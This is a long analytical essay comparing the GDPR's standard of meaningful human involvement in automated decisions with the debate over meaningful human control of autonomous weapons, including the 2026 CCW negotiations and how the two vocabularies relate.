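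Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". The group replaced this phrase with "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it, because a network may combine different sensors and weapons from one attack to the next. The new wording, read literally, could cover a sensor that merely might supply data to a targeting system.

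Rules can be weak even when the definition is broad. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had supported the draft's definition and prohibitions before the session. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and singled out its paragraph on the human role. But American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that they included a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

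*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), gives more of the *Post*'s findings. In a closed meeting, the US and Russian delegations also removed requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, so smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Predictability and reliability are part of the first element on Moyes's list. Human review is the safeguard closest to the Working Party's standard.

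The American position may change again. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed updating rather than replacing.

The CCW's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she conceded that others might view it less favorably.

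In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, reported that the mandate became weaker overnight. In this account, the text proposed at about two in the morning still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three. The agreed text leaves open the legal status of any future instrument, so for now the CCW has no binding rule on what counts as meaningful human control.

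### The two standards side by side

The two standards rarely, if ever, apply to the same decision, because the GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security. A lawyer would therefore seldom have to choose between them. The comparison is mainly useful to people who want to apply ideas from one field to the other.

| Question | Meaningful human involvement | Meaningful human control of weapons |
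|---|---|---|
| What does the human control? | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The use of force, though people disagree about whether this means each attack, the critical functions or the weapon system |
| Whom does the standard protect? | The data subject | Mainly civilians and others whom the law of war protects; for many campaigners, also combatants, whom a machine should not choose to kill |
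| What follows if the standard is missed? | The decision is solely automated, which the EU GDPR forbids unless an exception applies | No agreed consequence specific to the standard, though the attack may break the existing law of war |
| When does the human act? | Before the decision takes effect | During design, testing, planning and launch, and sometimes until impact |
| One decision or a whole system? | One decision | Either, depending on the definition |
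| Who must prove it? | Usually the controller | No settled rule; states review the legality of their own new weapons |
| Can the affected person contest the result? | Yes, through a regulator or a court, and by requesting human intervention after many lawful solely automated decisions | The standard gives them no such right |

The row on proof is qualified with "usually" because of cases like the German claims against credit agencies, in which claimants must first show that a refusal followed their score.

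The CCW definition that states agreed on in September 2026 and Article 22 both depend on the absence of a human. Article 22 applies when nobody is meaningfully involved in a particular decision, whereas the CCW definition applies when a system is *capable* of attacking without human intervention. A weapon with an automatic mode may therefore fall within the definition even if its crew approves every shot. A bank's software can usually refuse loans unaided too, but its decisions stay outside Article 22 if a loan officer properly assesses each application.

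If meaningful involvement and meaningful control were the same concept, any conduct that met one standard should also meet the other. The following cases test this.

### An operator and a clerk with seconds to decide

An air force operator has eight seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes. The screen shows a location, the label "weapons store" and a confidence score of 0.9. The law of war allows attacks only on military targets, and forbids them if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The operator cannot judge either point from this screen, because it does not show what supports the label or who is in the building.

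This is the button-pressing that Article 36 wanted to exclude. The operator also does not make the informed decision that Horowitz and Scharre require. If nobody else has assessed the targets, the approval only adds delay.

The conclusion changes if analysts have studied the building for two days, a military lawyer has considered the risk to civilians, and the operator only has to check that no bus has stopped outside. Eight seconds may be enough for that. The operator is then like the benefits official who signs decisions that caseworkers have already assessed. In both cases, meaningful control or involvement depends on whether someone with the power to change the outcome has examined the case, even if someone else gives the final approval.

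An assessment of a target can go out of date much faster than an assessment of a loan applicant. The applicant's income is unlikely to change in the day between the review and the decision letter, but a family may enter a building while the missile is in the air. This is why Moyes included the possibility of timely intervention in meaningful human control. A loan decision rarely needs such intervention once a reviewer has finished with the file.

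The review requirement that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed would have been directly relevant to this operator. But it might not have been enough, because a military could have counted eight seconds in front of a screen as a review unless states had also agreed on what a review must include.

The clerk who spends eight seconds on each loan refusal clearly fails the Working Party's test. The clerk also fails the tests for weapons operators, for nearly the same reason: the clerk has too little information to make an informed decision or to notice an unlawful refusal.

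If the clerk's involvement is not meaningful, the bank may still be able to rely on a contract or on consent, and to offer a later review and correct a wrong refusal. Nobody can correct a fatal strike, which is a strong argument for demanding more from the weapon's operator than from the clerk.

A soldier under fire may have to act on poor information, and the law of war judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known at the time. A bank, by contrast, can delay its answer until someone has read the application, so it should not be able to justify an eight-second review by pointing to the number of applications. More is at stake with weapons, but the standard for them also has to allow for more urgency, so it is hard to say in general which of the two standards is stricter.

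The answer is less certain for both people under the tracking and tracing definition. Suppose the bank's head of credit thoroughly understands the scoring model, accepts responsibility for it and has made sure it responds to the facts that should affect a loan. The system might then be under meaningful human control, with or without the clerk. Under Article 22, however, the head of credit's general knowledge cannot replace an assessment of the individual application.

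### A benefits system that nobody reviews case by case

A city spends a year designing software that decides housing benefit claims. Lawyers check its rules against the statute, and groups representing tenants and disabled people test it with hundreds of invented households. The software raises the payment when a claimant loses a job, and it does not treat a home as abandoned when the claimant goes into hospital. The official in charge understands the system, publishes its error rates and accepts responsibility for its results. No caseworker looks at any claim before the decision is sent.

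This system plausibly satisfies both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. It responds to the reasons that should determine the benefit, and its results can be traced to a person who understands it. But nobody takes part in the individual decisions, so they are solely automated and the city still needs one of Article 22's exceptions.

Someone who does not want to separate the two concepts could reply that the system does not track every relevant reason. For example, a claimant's former partner may have moved out in March but still be named on the lease. If the software has no field for this, it may count the former partner's salary and refuse the claim, whereas a caseworker would have noticed that the partner had moved out.

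This reply shows that tracking is more demanding than it first appears, and that careful design may require the software to pass unusual claims to a person. But the concepts still differ, because even if the software had a field for former partners and decided every claim correctly, its decisions would be solely automated.

Conversely, human involvement can be present where meaningful human control is missing. The insurance reviewers in the Dutch authority's example could still meet the Working Party's requirements, even though their employer tells them not to favour policyholders too often. But the system of software and reviewers fails the tracking condition, because it responds to the company's interest in saving money at the expense of people with valid claims.

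Article 36's own definition is closer to the data protection standard than the philosophers' definition is, because it requires control over individual attacks. A weapon that its designers understood well but released to choose its own attacks for a month would not meet that requirement. An attack is still a larger unit than a decision about one person. An officer may properly decide to strike a column of twelve armoured vehicles without knowing anything about the people inside, but a benefits office could not decide twelve people's claims as a group and say that a human had considered each of them.

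### A supervisor who can only abort

Some defensive weapons have to react faster than people can. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) describes systems that protect vehicles by shooting at incoming rockets, and air defences with automatic modes for when many threats arrive at once. Many countries use them under human supervision.

A ship's defensive gun might fire automatically at anything approaching like a missile, while a supervisor watches the radar and can stop the gun but cannot choose its targets. If a missile is fifteen seconds away, the supervisor has time to notice an obvious mistake, such as the gun targeting a friendly helicopter returning on its expected route, but not to assess each object.

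The gun could still meet Horowitz and Scharre's criteria for meaningful human control. The captain made an informed decision to switch on the automatic mode and knew that no airliners were due in the area. Engineers had tested the gun, and the crew had trained with it. Leaving the same gun on automatic near a busy airport would be much harder to defend, even though the gun and its abort button would be unchanged. Most of the control therefore lies in deciding when and where to use the gun.

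Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the amount of human control required should vary with the weapon and the situation. They give the human three roles: preventing unlawful attacks when the machine fails, being accountable for the result, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. A supervisor with an abort button can partly perform the first role. The third matters much more when the target might be a crewed aircraft than when it is an unmanned rocket.

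The agreed CCW definition refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, so it may not cover a weapon that only intercepts rockets. It is less clear whether the definition excludes a gun that can also shoot down piloted aircraft. States could reasonably disagree about whether a supervisor's chance to abort counts as "intervention by a human being", particularly if the supervisor has never used it.

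A bank could copy this arrangement by sending each automated refusal after ten minutes unless a supervisor stops it. If the supervisor reads every application within the ten minutes and deliberately lets the justified refusals go out, a person has assessed each case. The supervisor can change the result by stopping a refusal, even though refusals don't need the supervisor's approval to go out. Any refusal sent before the supervisor has time to read the application is solely automated.

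The gun may therefore be acceptable with a supervisor whose involvement would not count as meaningful in a bank's loan decision. Loan decisions lack the urgency that justifies the gun's automatic mode, and they affect applicants who have an interest in a fair hearing, whereas the gun fires at rockets. The gun supervisor's role is closer to the lower standard in the UK's rules for the intelligence services, which require only an opportunity to influence the decision.

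### Which conditions coincide

Information, time, authority and competence matter under both standards. The operator and the clerk contribute little unless they know what the machine has left out, have time to consider it, are free to reject the result and understand the task. Formal powers that a person cannot use in practice count for little in either field.

These conditions differ in content, though. A loan officer needs information about one applicant, while a weapon operator needs information about the target, its surroundings and how the weapon will behave. The loan officer needs authority to change a result, whereas the operator may need authority to call off an attack that has already begun.

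The overlap is also weaker evidence of a single concept than it seems. Anyone who is supposed to exercise judgment over a machine's output needs these four things, whether a doctor using diagnostic software or a pilot using an autopilot. Two serious attempts to rule out human involvement in name only would therefore probably produce similar lists.

Only the weapons standard requires reliable technology. A loan officer who decides independently can keep a decision outside Article 22 even if the bank's scores are nearly random. But an attentive operator cannot make up for a missile that flies unpredictably, so Moyes also sets requirements for the weapon, as do Horowitz and Scharre.

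The two concepts also assign responsibility differently. The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system and can fairly answer for what it does. The GDPR makes the controller answerable, which is usually an organisation and not a junior reviewer. Article 36 and other campaigners worry more that nobody will be answerable for a death.

Meaningful human involvement requires assessing each individual and letting the affected person take part in the process. Both are optional in much of the weapons debate. The tenant whose former partner is still on the lease can explain this to a reviewer and ask for a new decision. None of the definitions of meaningful human control includes a comparable chance for the people inside a targeted building to say that the computer is wrong.

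## Whether the two vocabularies merged

Since 2018, ethicists, legislators and campaigners have discussed autonomous weapons and automated decisions about people in the same documents. A few scholars treat the two standards as versions of one idea. But no law applies a single standard to both, and there is no direct evidence that the Working Party took the word "meaningful" from the weapons debate.

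"Merged" could mean any of four things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One field took the word from the other | The right order of dates, plus a trace such as a citation, an early draft or a shared author |
| Later texts cite both standards | A document that refers to both; the evidence is stronger if its author uses one standard to interpret the other |
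| Both fields now use the same criteria | Lists of conditions that match even where the two settings differ |
| One legal standard covers both | A treaty, statute or judgment that applies a single test to both |

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A scholar can cite both standards in a footnote without changing either, and two lists of criteria can match even if neither author knew of the other's work.

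### Two policy texts from March 2018

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the European Commission, adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* on 9 March 2018, a month after the Working Party's final guidelines. The statement's rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, defined meaningful human control through tracking and tracing in a paper published the same year.

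The group wrote that meaningful human control was "first suggested for constraining the development and utilisation of future weapon systems", and cited Article 36 in a footnote. By then the phrase had spread to debates about self-driving cars, and the group saw a broad consensus, there and in debates about weapons, that such control was essential for moral responsibility.

A page earlier, the group used words much closer to data protection law, writing that human dignity implies that "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern people. "Human intervention" is the GDPR's term. The group's examples of smart systems included software that classifies people or imposes fines, and it objected to deciding about humans in the way we decide about objects or data.

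Yet the statement does not mention the GDPR or Article 22. Even when discussing data protection, the European Group on Ethics referred only to a debate about new rights, including a "right to meaningful human contact". It also justified the two phrases differently, grounding human intervention in the dignity of the person affected and human control in the moral responsibility of the person who uses the machine. A reader could still take both as expressing one principle, since they appear in the same short section. But the statement only places similar ideas side by side, even though van den Hoven, who drafted it, was unusually well placed to connect the weapons phrase to Article 22.

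*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a French government report from the same month, does cite Article 22. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led the work on it. A section called "How Do We Stay in Control?" first discusses software that predicts crime or advises judges. Villani's team worried that if an algorithm classified a prisoner as dangerous, a judge would find it easier to follow it than to study the file and free him. They quoted a rule from France's data protection law, noted that Article 22 repeats its substance, and asked for procedures that always make a human responsible. The next heading is about lethal autonomous weapons.

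Villani's team asked how people stay in control of both automated decision systems and weapons, but they did not apply Article 22 to weapons. When discussing lethal force, they referred to humanity's ultimate responsibility rather than meaningful human control. The word "meaningful" in the English title is unrelated to either standard. The French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, is about giving AI a purpose or direction.

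### Two resolutions from 2021

In January 2021 the European Parliament addressed civil and military AI in one non-legislative resolution. Members adopted it by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted humans to be able to "exert meaningful control" over AI systems used in defence, so that people could take responsibility for them. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* quoted a stricter rule for lethal force, under which "a human exercising meaningful control and judgement" must always make the decision to select and attack a target.

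For decision-making more generally, the members used different words. The committee report behind the resolution said that people must always have "ultimate responsibility for decision-making processes", so that someone can identify the human responsible. Automated Decision Research (2022) quoted this passage in *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions*. This requirement is weaker than the Working Party's, because a bank could meet it by naming a responsible person, even if no one assessed the individual application.

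Members of the Parliament also wanted humans to be able to correct or disable any AI system that behaves unexpectedly, which resembles the AI Act's later rules on human oversight. The resolution therefore applies a broad principle of human control to both civil and military systems, but the reported wording on "meaningful control" is about defence and is not linked to Article 22.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights used the weapons phrase more broadly. Its 2021 resolution on the need for a study of human rights and AI noted the concerns raised by "autonomous systems that are not under meaningful human control". This wording, which Automated Decision Research also quoted, could describe a program that refuses benefits as well as an armed drone.

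The Commission also called on African states to develop AI in a way that respects dignity, privacy and transparency. In the quoted passages, it did not tie "meaningful human control" to Article 22, and it had little reason to, since the GDPR is EU law. Its resolution shows that the phrase had become a general expression for human authority over machines, but not that the Commission had adopted the data protection standard.

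### How weapons campaigners use the GDPR

Automated Decision Research is the monitoring and research team of Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. For its September 2022 report, the team identified forty states with published AI policies and compared governments' statements about civilian AI with their statements about weapons. It argued that their concern about civilian systems should be "taken as validation for parallel and related concerns in the military space". By this reasoning, a government that worries about biased software in a benefits office should also worry about biased software that selects targets.

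Automated Decision Research relied on the GDPR twice. In its chapter on explainability, it cited the duties to process data transparently and to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In its chapter on accountability, it quoted Article 22(1) and listed the rights to correct data, complain to a regulator, go to court and receive compensation.

It did not use the Working Party's guidelines or ask what "solely" means. This is surprising because the Working Party had officially rejected the kind of nominal human role that Article 36 had campaigned against. Campaigners could have argued that governments should not accept an operator who confirms every target, since European regulators don't accept a clerk who confirms every loan refusal.

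Campaigners might be wary of that argument because Article 22 allows solely automated decisions when a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A government that wanted autonomous weapons could point out that European law does not require a human in every serious decision, and propose a law authorising automated attacks. Campaigners would have to reply that someone killed by mistake cannot contest the decision, as a wrongly refused applicant can.

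The report's most useful comparison is about explanations. In civilian rules, an explanation is largely for the person affected, who may want to challenge the decision. In the weapons talks, states had mostly discussed what commanders and operators need to understand. Automated Decision Research wanted states to start from the rights of the people a weapon might harm. It accepted that transparency and outside scrutiny are harder to achieve in war.

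In this case, the idea that affected people have rights did pass from data protection into the weapons debate. But the phrase "meaningful human control" appears in the body of the report only in the quotation from the African Commission, so the campaigners did not connect it with Article 22.

### Scholars who discuss both

In 2019, Ben Wagner, a researcher then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used a third noun, "agency", in the subtitle of the article *Liable, but Not in Control*, which refers to "meaningful human agency". Its main concept is "quasi-automation", which the abstract defines as including humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. Wagner examined three cases: self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and the moderation of social media posts.

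Wagner explained the link to data protection law on 30 April 2019, when he gave evidence to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. According to the transcript, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019), he said that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions to evade legal rules, sometimes after looking at them for three to five seconds. He then cited his article and the Working Party's guidelines for the view that human intervention is meaningful only if people have enough time, training and support.

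Wagner then applied the Working Party's standard to machines that can kill. He said that the driver of a self-driving car needs enough time to stop it or change course, and that it was unclear whether the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes could override the automated system enough to control the plane. The Working Party had written about decisions such as loans, so Wagner was taking its standard well beyond Article 22.

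The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified at the same hearing and raised the subject of killer drones. He said that a machine lacks the moral understanding that might lead a person to disobey an order to kill, and he urged Canada to help lead talks on a ban. The committee heard about both rubber-stamped decisions and autonomous weapons that afternoon. Wagner's argument would apply easily to a drone operator with five seconds to approve a target, but in his answer on the guidelines he discussed cars and aircraft, then insurance and government services.

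Douer and Meyer, who tested the entropy measure of human responsibility, mentioned the GDPR and weapons policy together. Their formula works in either field, since an operator who approves every target and a clerk who confirms every refusal would both score zero.

Using the same formula does not mean the two fields apply the same standard. A measure based on the operator's response to each target does not count the decision about where and when to switch a weapon on.

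A philosopher writing in 2022 came closest to saying that the vocabularies had merged. The author described American weapons policy, the CCW talks, the EU's plans for AI oversight and the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions (Article 22) as efforts to ensure "meaningful human control". This connects the weapons phrase to Article 22, but only by giving different rules the same name. The GDPR does not contain the phrase, and the United States chose "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The author also allowed that, in its narrowest sense, meaningful human control might just mean that a person presses a button. The campaign group Article 36 and the Working Party both used "meaningful" to exclude this kind of involvement.

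The same author gave a good reason to doubt that one standard could serve both fields. People want human control for various purposes, including safety, responsibility, dignity, consent and public trust. These purposes require humans in different roles, and a single phrase can hide the choice between them. If the aim is legal responsibility, a system's owner could answer for it without seeing any individual case, but respecting the dignity of the person harmed may require a human to take the final step.

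### What regulators cite

The EDPS drew on both literatures in its 2025 TechDispatch. It cited a 2021 paper by Methnani and colleagues, *Let Me Take Over*, whose subtitle refers to "meaningful human control", to support the practical point that people often cannot take over from a machine immediately in a dangerous situation. It also cited Wagner's "quasi-automation" and illustrated it with HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided what to do with a suspect but often followed the tool's recommendation.

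Even so, the EDPS did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" when it defined "meaningful" oversight. It mentioned weapon systems, along with aviation and healthcare, among the areas where a second person's check can make oversight more reliable. The EDPS plainly knew of research on meaningful human control, but used it as evidence about how people behave rather than as the source of a legal test.

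The Dutch data protection authority uses the term "meaningful human intervention". The British regulator, the ICO, uses "real human control" in its draft guidance. This is closer to the weapons phrase "meaningful human control", but the ICO does not make control a separate requirement.

Recent scholarship on the GDPR has also developed the Working Party's standard from within data protection law. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* builds on Lazcoz and de Hert's work and on the Spanish data protection authority's 2024 advice to consider reviewers' qualifications and diligence. It adds that organisations should have criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Researchers can therefore extend the standard considerably without drawing on the weapons debate.

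### Whether the criteria are now the same

Both fields have long held that a person needs information, time, authority and competence. Better evidence of a merger would be each field adopting conditions that used to be specific to the other. This has happened to some extent, but mostly in advice and proposals.

Moyes's first element of meaningful human control was predictable and reliable technology, which the Working Party did not require. The EDPS has moved towards it, arguing that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system. It wants systems to stop or change their behaviour when conditions exceed those they were built for. For example, software that assesses benefit claims should alert a caseworker when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. Similarly, a missile should not attack outside the conditions in which engineers tested it.

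However, the EDPS offered this as design advice, and Article 22 still has no condition that the technology be reliable.

Automated Decision Research wanted to move in the opposite direction and give the people affected by weapons a place in the rules. States have not done so in the CCW talks. The reported American and Russian changes of September 2026 moved the draft text away from data protection law by removing human review of targets and the reliability that the EDPS had recently recommended for civilian systems.

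The claim that both fields use the same criteria is therefore partly true of researchers' and regulators' lists, which overlap a great deal. It is not true of the binding rules or of the text that the CCW's experts agreed on.

### Whether one legal standard covers both

A single legal standard would require a court or authority to apply the same test to a refused loan and a missile strike. Existing law makes this very unlikely. The GDPR does not cover national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The CCW has no binding rule on human control.

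The boundary depends on the activity, so the same software can fall on both sides of it. Suppose a program rates people as security risks. An immigration office uses the rating to refuse someone a visa, and an army uses the same rating to decide whom to attack. The visa applicant can ask whether an official properly assessed the application, and can go to court if nobody did. The law of war governs the attack and does not give the targeted person a right to a human decision.

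Legislators have sometimes chosen different standards even within one statute. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 requires meaningful human involvement in police decisions, but only an opportunity for human influence in decisions by the intelligence services. If Parliament was unwilling to apply one test to both, it would probably be even less willing to extend that test to the armed forces.

The fourth claim, that the two vocabularies have merged, is false for now. The European Parliament's 2021 resolution comes closest to a common text, because it covers civil and military uses of AI and puts both under human control. But nobody can enforce it against a bank or an army, and its strictest wording is reserved for lethal force.

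### Borrowing from the weapons debate

Article 36 wrote about meaningful human control in 2013, four years before the Working Party's draft guidelines, so it cannot have taken the word "meaningful" from them. The Working Party could have taken it from the weapons debate.

There is a reasonable case that the Working Party took the word "meaningful" from the debate on weapons. By October 2017, campaigners, think tanks and a UN research institute had published papers on meaningful human control, and diplomats had discussed it in Geneva. The Working Party used "meaningful" for the same purpose as the campaign group Article 36, to rule out cases where a person merely approves what a computer proposes. The European Group on Ethics knew the weapons phrase well by March 2018, which suggests that people who worked on technology policy in Brussels were familiar with it. The Working Party's drafters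 could have picked it up from a conference or a newspaper without reading a paper on weapons.

The main reason to doubt this is the lack of any trace. None of the sources the Working Party listed has a title about weapons. The European Group on Ethics was a different body, and its statement came five months after the draft guidelines, so the statement is weak evidence of what the drafters had read.

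The Working Party's choice of nouns is another reason to doubt that it borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control". People who borrow a set phrase usually keep it whole, as the African Commission did. The Working Party's draft referred to meaningful "oversight", "intervention" and "input", and it never settled on "control". It seems to have used "meaningful" to strengthen several ordinary nouns.

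The underlying idea is also older in data protection law than in the weapons debate. The Commission warned in 1992 about decision-makers who defer to software, and from 2010 German law treated a decision as solely automated if no person had made a substantive assessment. At most, the Working Party took a word from the weapons debate and applied it to an idea already present in data protection law.

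An early draft of the guidelines or an email between the officials who wrote this passage could show whether they borrowed from the weapons debate. A comment such as "compare the Geneva talks" would make borrowing very likely. Without such evidence, borrowing is possible but unproven.

### A common legal adjective

Lawyers often use "meaningful" to rule out something that exists only in form. The Working Party could have taken the word from the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information" about automated decisions, which has nothing to do with weapons.

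Other texts use "meaningful" to describe things besides human control of weapons or human review of decisions. The OECD's AI principles call for "meaningful information", and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics calls for a "meaningful explanation", as Automated Decision Research records. These texts are later than the Working Party's draft, so they do not show where the Working Party found the word.

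This explanation also fits the draft's use of "meaningful" with different nouns. If the word was just a useful adjective, the drafters had no reason to attach it to the same noun each time.

One objection to this explanation is that it could account for nearly any two documents that share a common word. It also doesn't explain why the drafters chose "meaningful" over other adjectives that would have served, such as "genuine". German legislators had written of a "substantive" assessment, and the AI Act later required that people be able to oversee systems "effectively".

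A further difficulty is that the link between the two provisions is clear only in English. The Dutch version of the GDPR calls the information useful (*nuttige informatie*) rather than meaningful, and the Dutch government's AI plan does the same. For the human reviewer, the Dutch authority uses *betekenisvol*, the literal translation of "meaningful". The difference matters less if officials drafted the guidelines in English, as seems likely, since they would have had the English wording in mind.

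Independent use is the most likely explanation for the word "meaningful", because it relies on a text the drafters certainly knew, while borrowing relies on texts they may not have known. But both explanations could be partly true. A drafter working from the GDPR's wording may have found "meaningful" a more natural way to describe a human's role after hearing it used that way about weapons.

### Research on people and automation

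A third possibility is that both fields learned from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, thirty years before Article 36's paper. She pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask that operator to check that it is working properly. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task".

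Her point applies to a clerk who sees a credit score based on 2,000 variables and to an operator who sees a target with a confidence score of 0.9. Later researchers studied why people in such positions accept wrong answers. According to the EDPS, a study by Cummings found that time pressure can worsen automation bias, particularly in aviation. If experts in both fields relied on this research, they would naturally have arrived at the same conditions about time, training and information.

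The research could also have reached lawyers by other routes. The EDPS lists a 2015 law review article by Jones, *The Ironies of Automation Law*, whose title adapts Bainbridge's. In November 2017 Privacy International cited a 1999 paper on automation bias in its response to the Working Party. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) traces the right in Article 22 partly to a technical requirement to keep "humans in the loop".

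The dates give less support to the idea that the vocabularies merged. Privacy International's response came after the Working Party had published its sentence on meaningful oversight, and the Working Party did not add the psychological research to its final list of sources. The Commission's warning about deference to software came seven years before the paper that Privacy International cited. Bainbridge's article is older than the warning, but anyone who had watched a busy official approve a stack of forms could have had the same worry without reading it.

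Human factors research also cannot explain the parts of Article 22 that concern the person affected. Engineers want to know whether the operator will catch an error, but a refused applicant may also want a chance to explain a missed payment, even if the score was accurate. Adam-Prassl traces the right to a human decision to a second origin in constitutional law, where one of the reasons for it is to protect individual dignity. He concludes that the right has failed to achieve any of its aims, and that the law should protect people's agency by means other than a human in the loop. That criticism would apply to much of the Working Party's standard, wherever its wording came from.

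The research is more convincing as an explanation of recent guidance. The EDPS openly used it in 2025, and it may well be why advice for reviewers now resembles advice for pilots and weapon operators. But it does not specifically explain why the Working Party chose the word "meaningful" eight years earlier.
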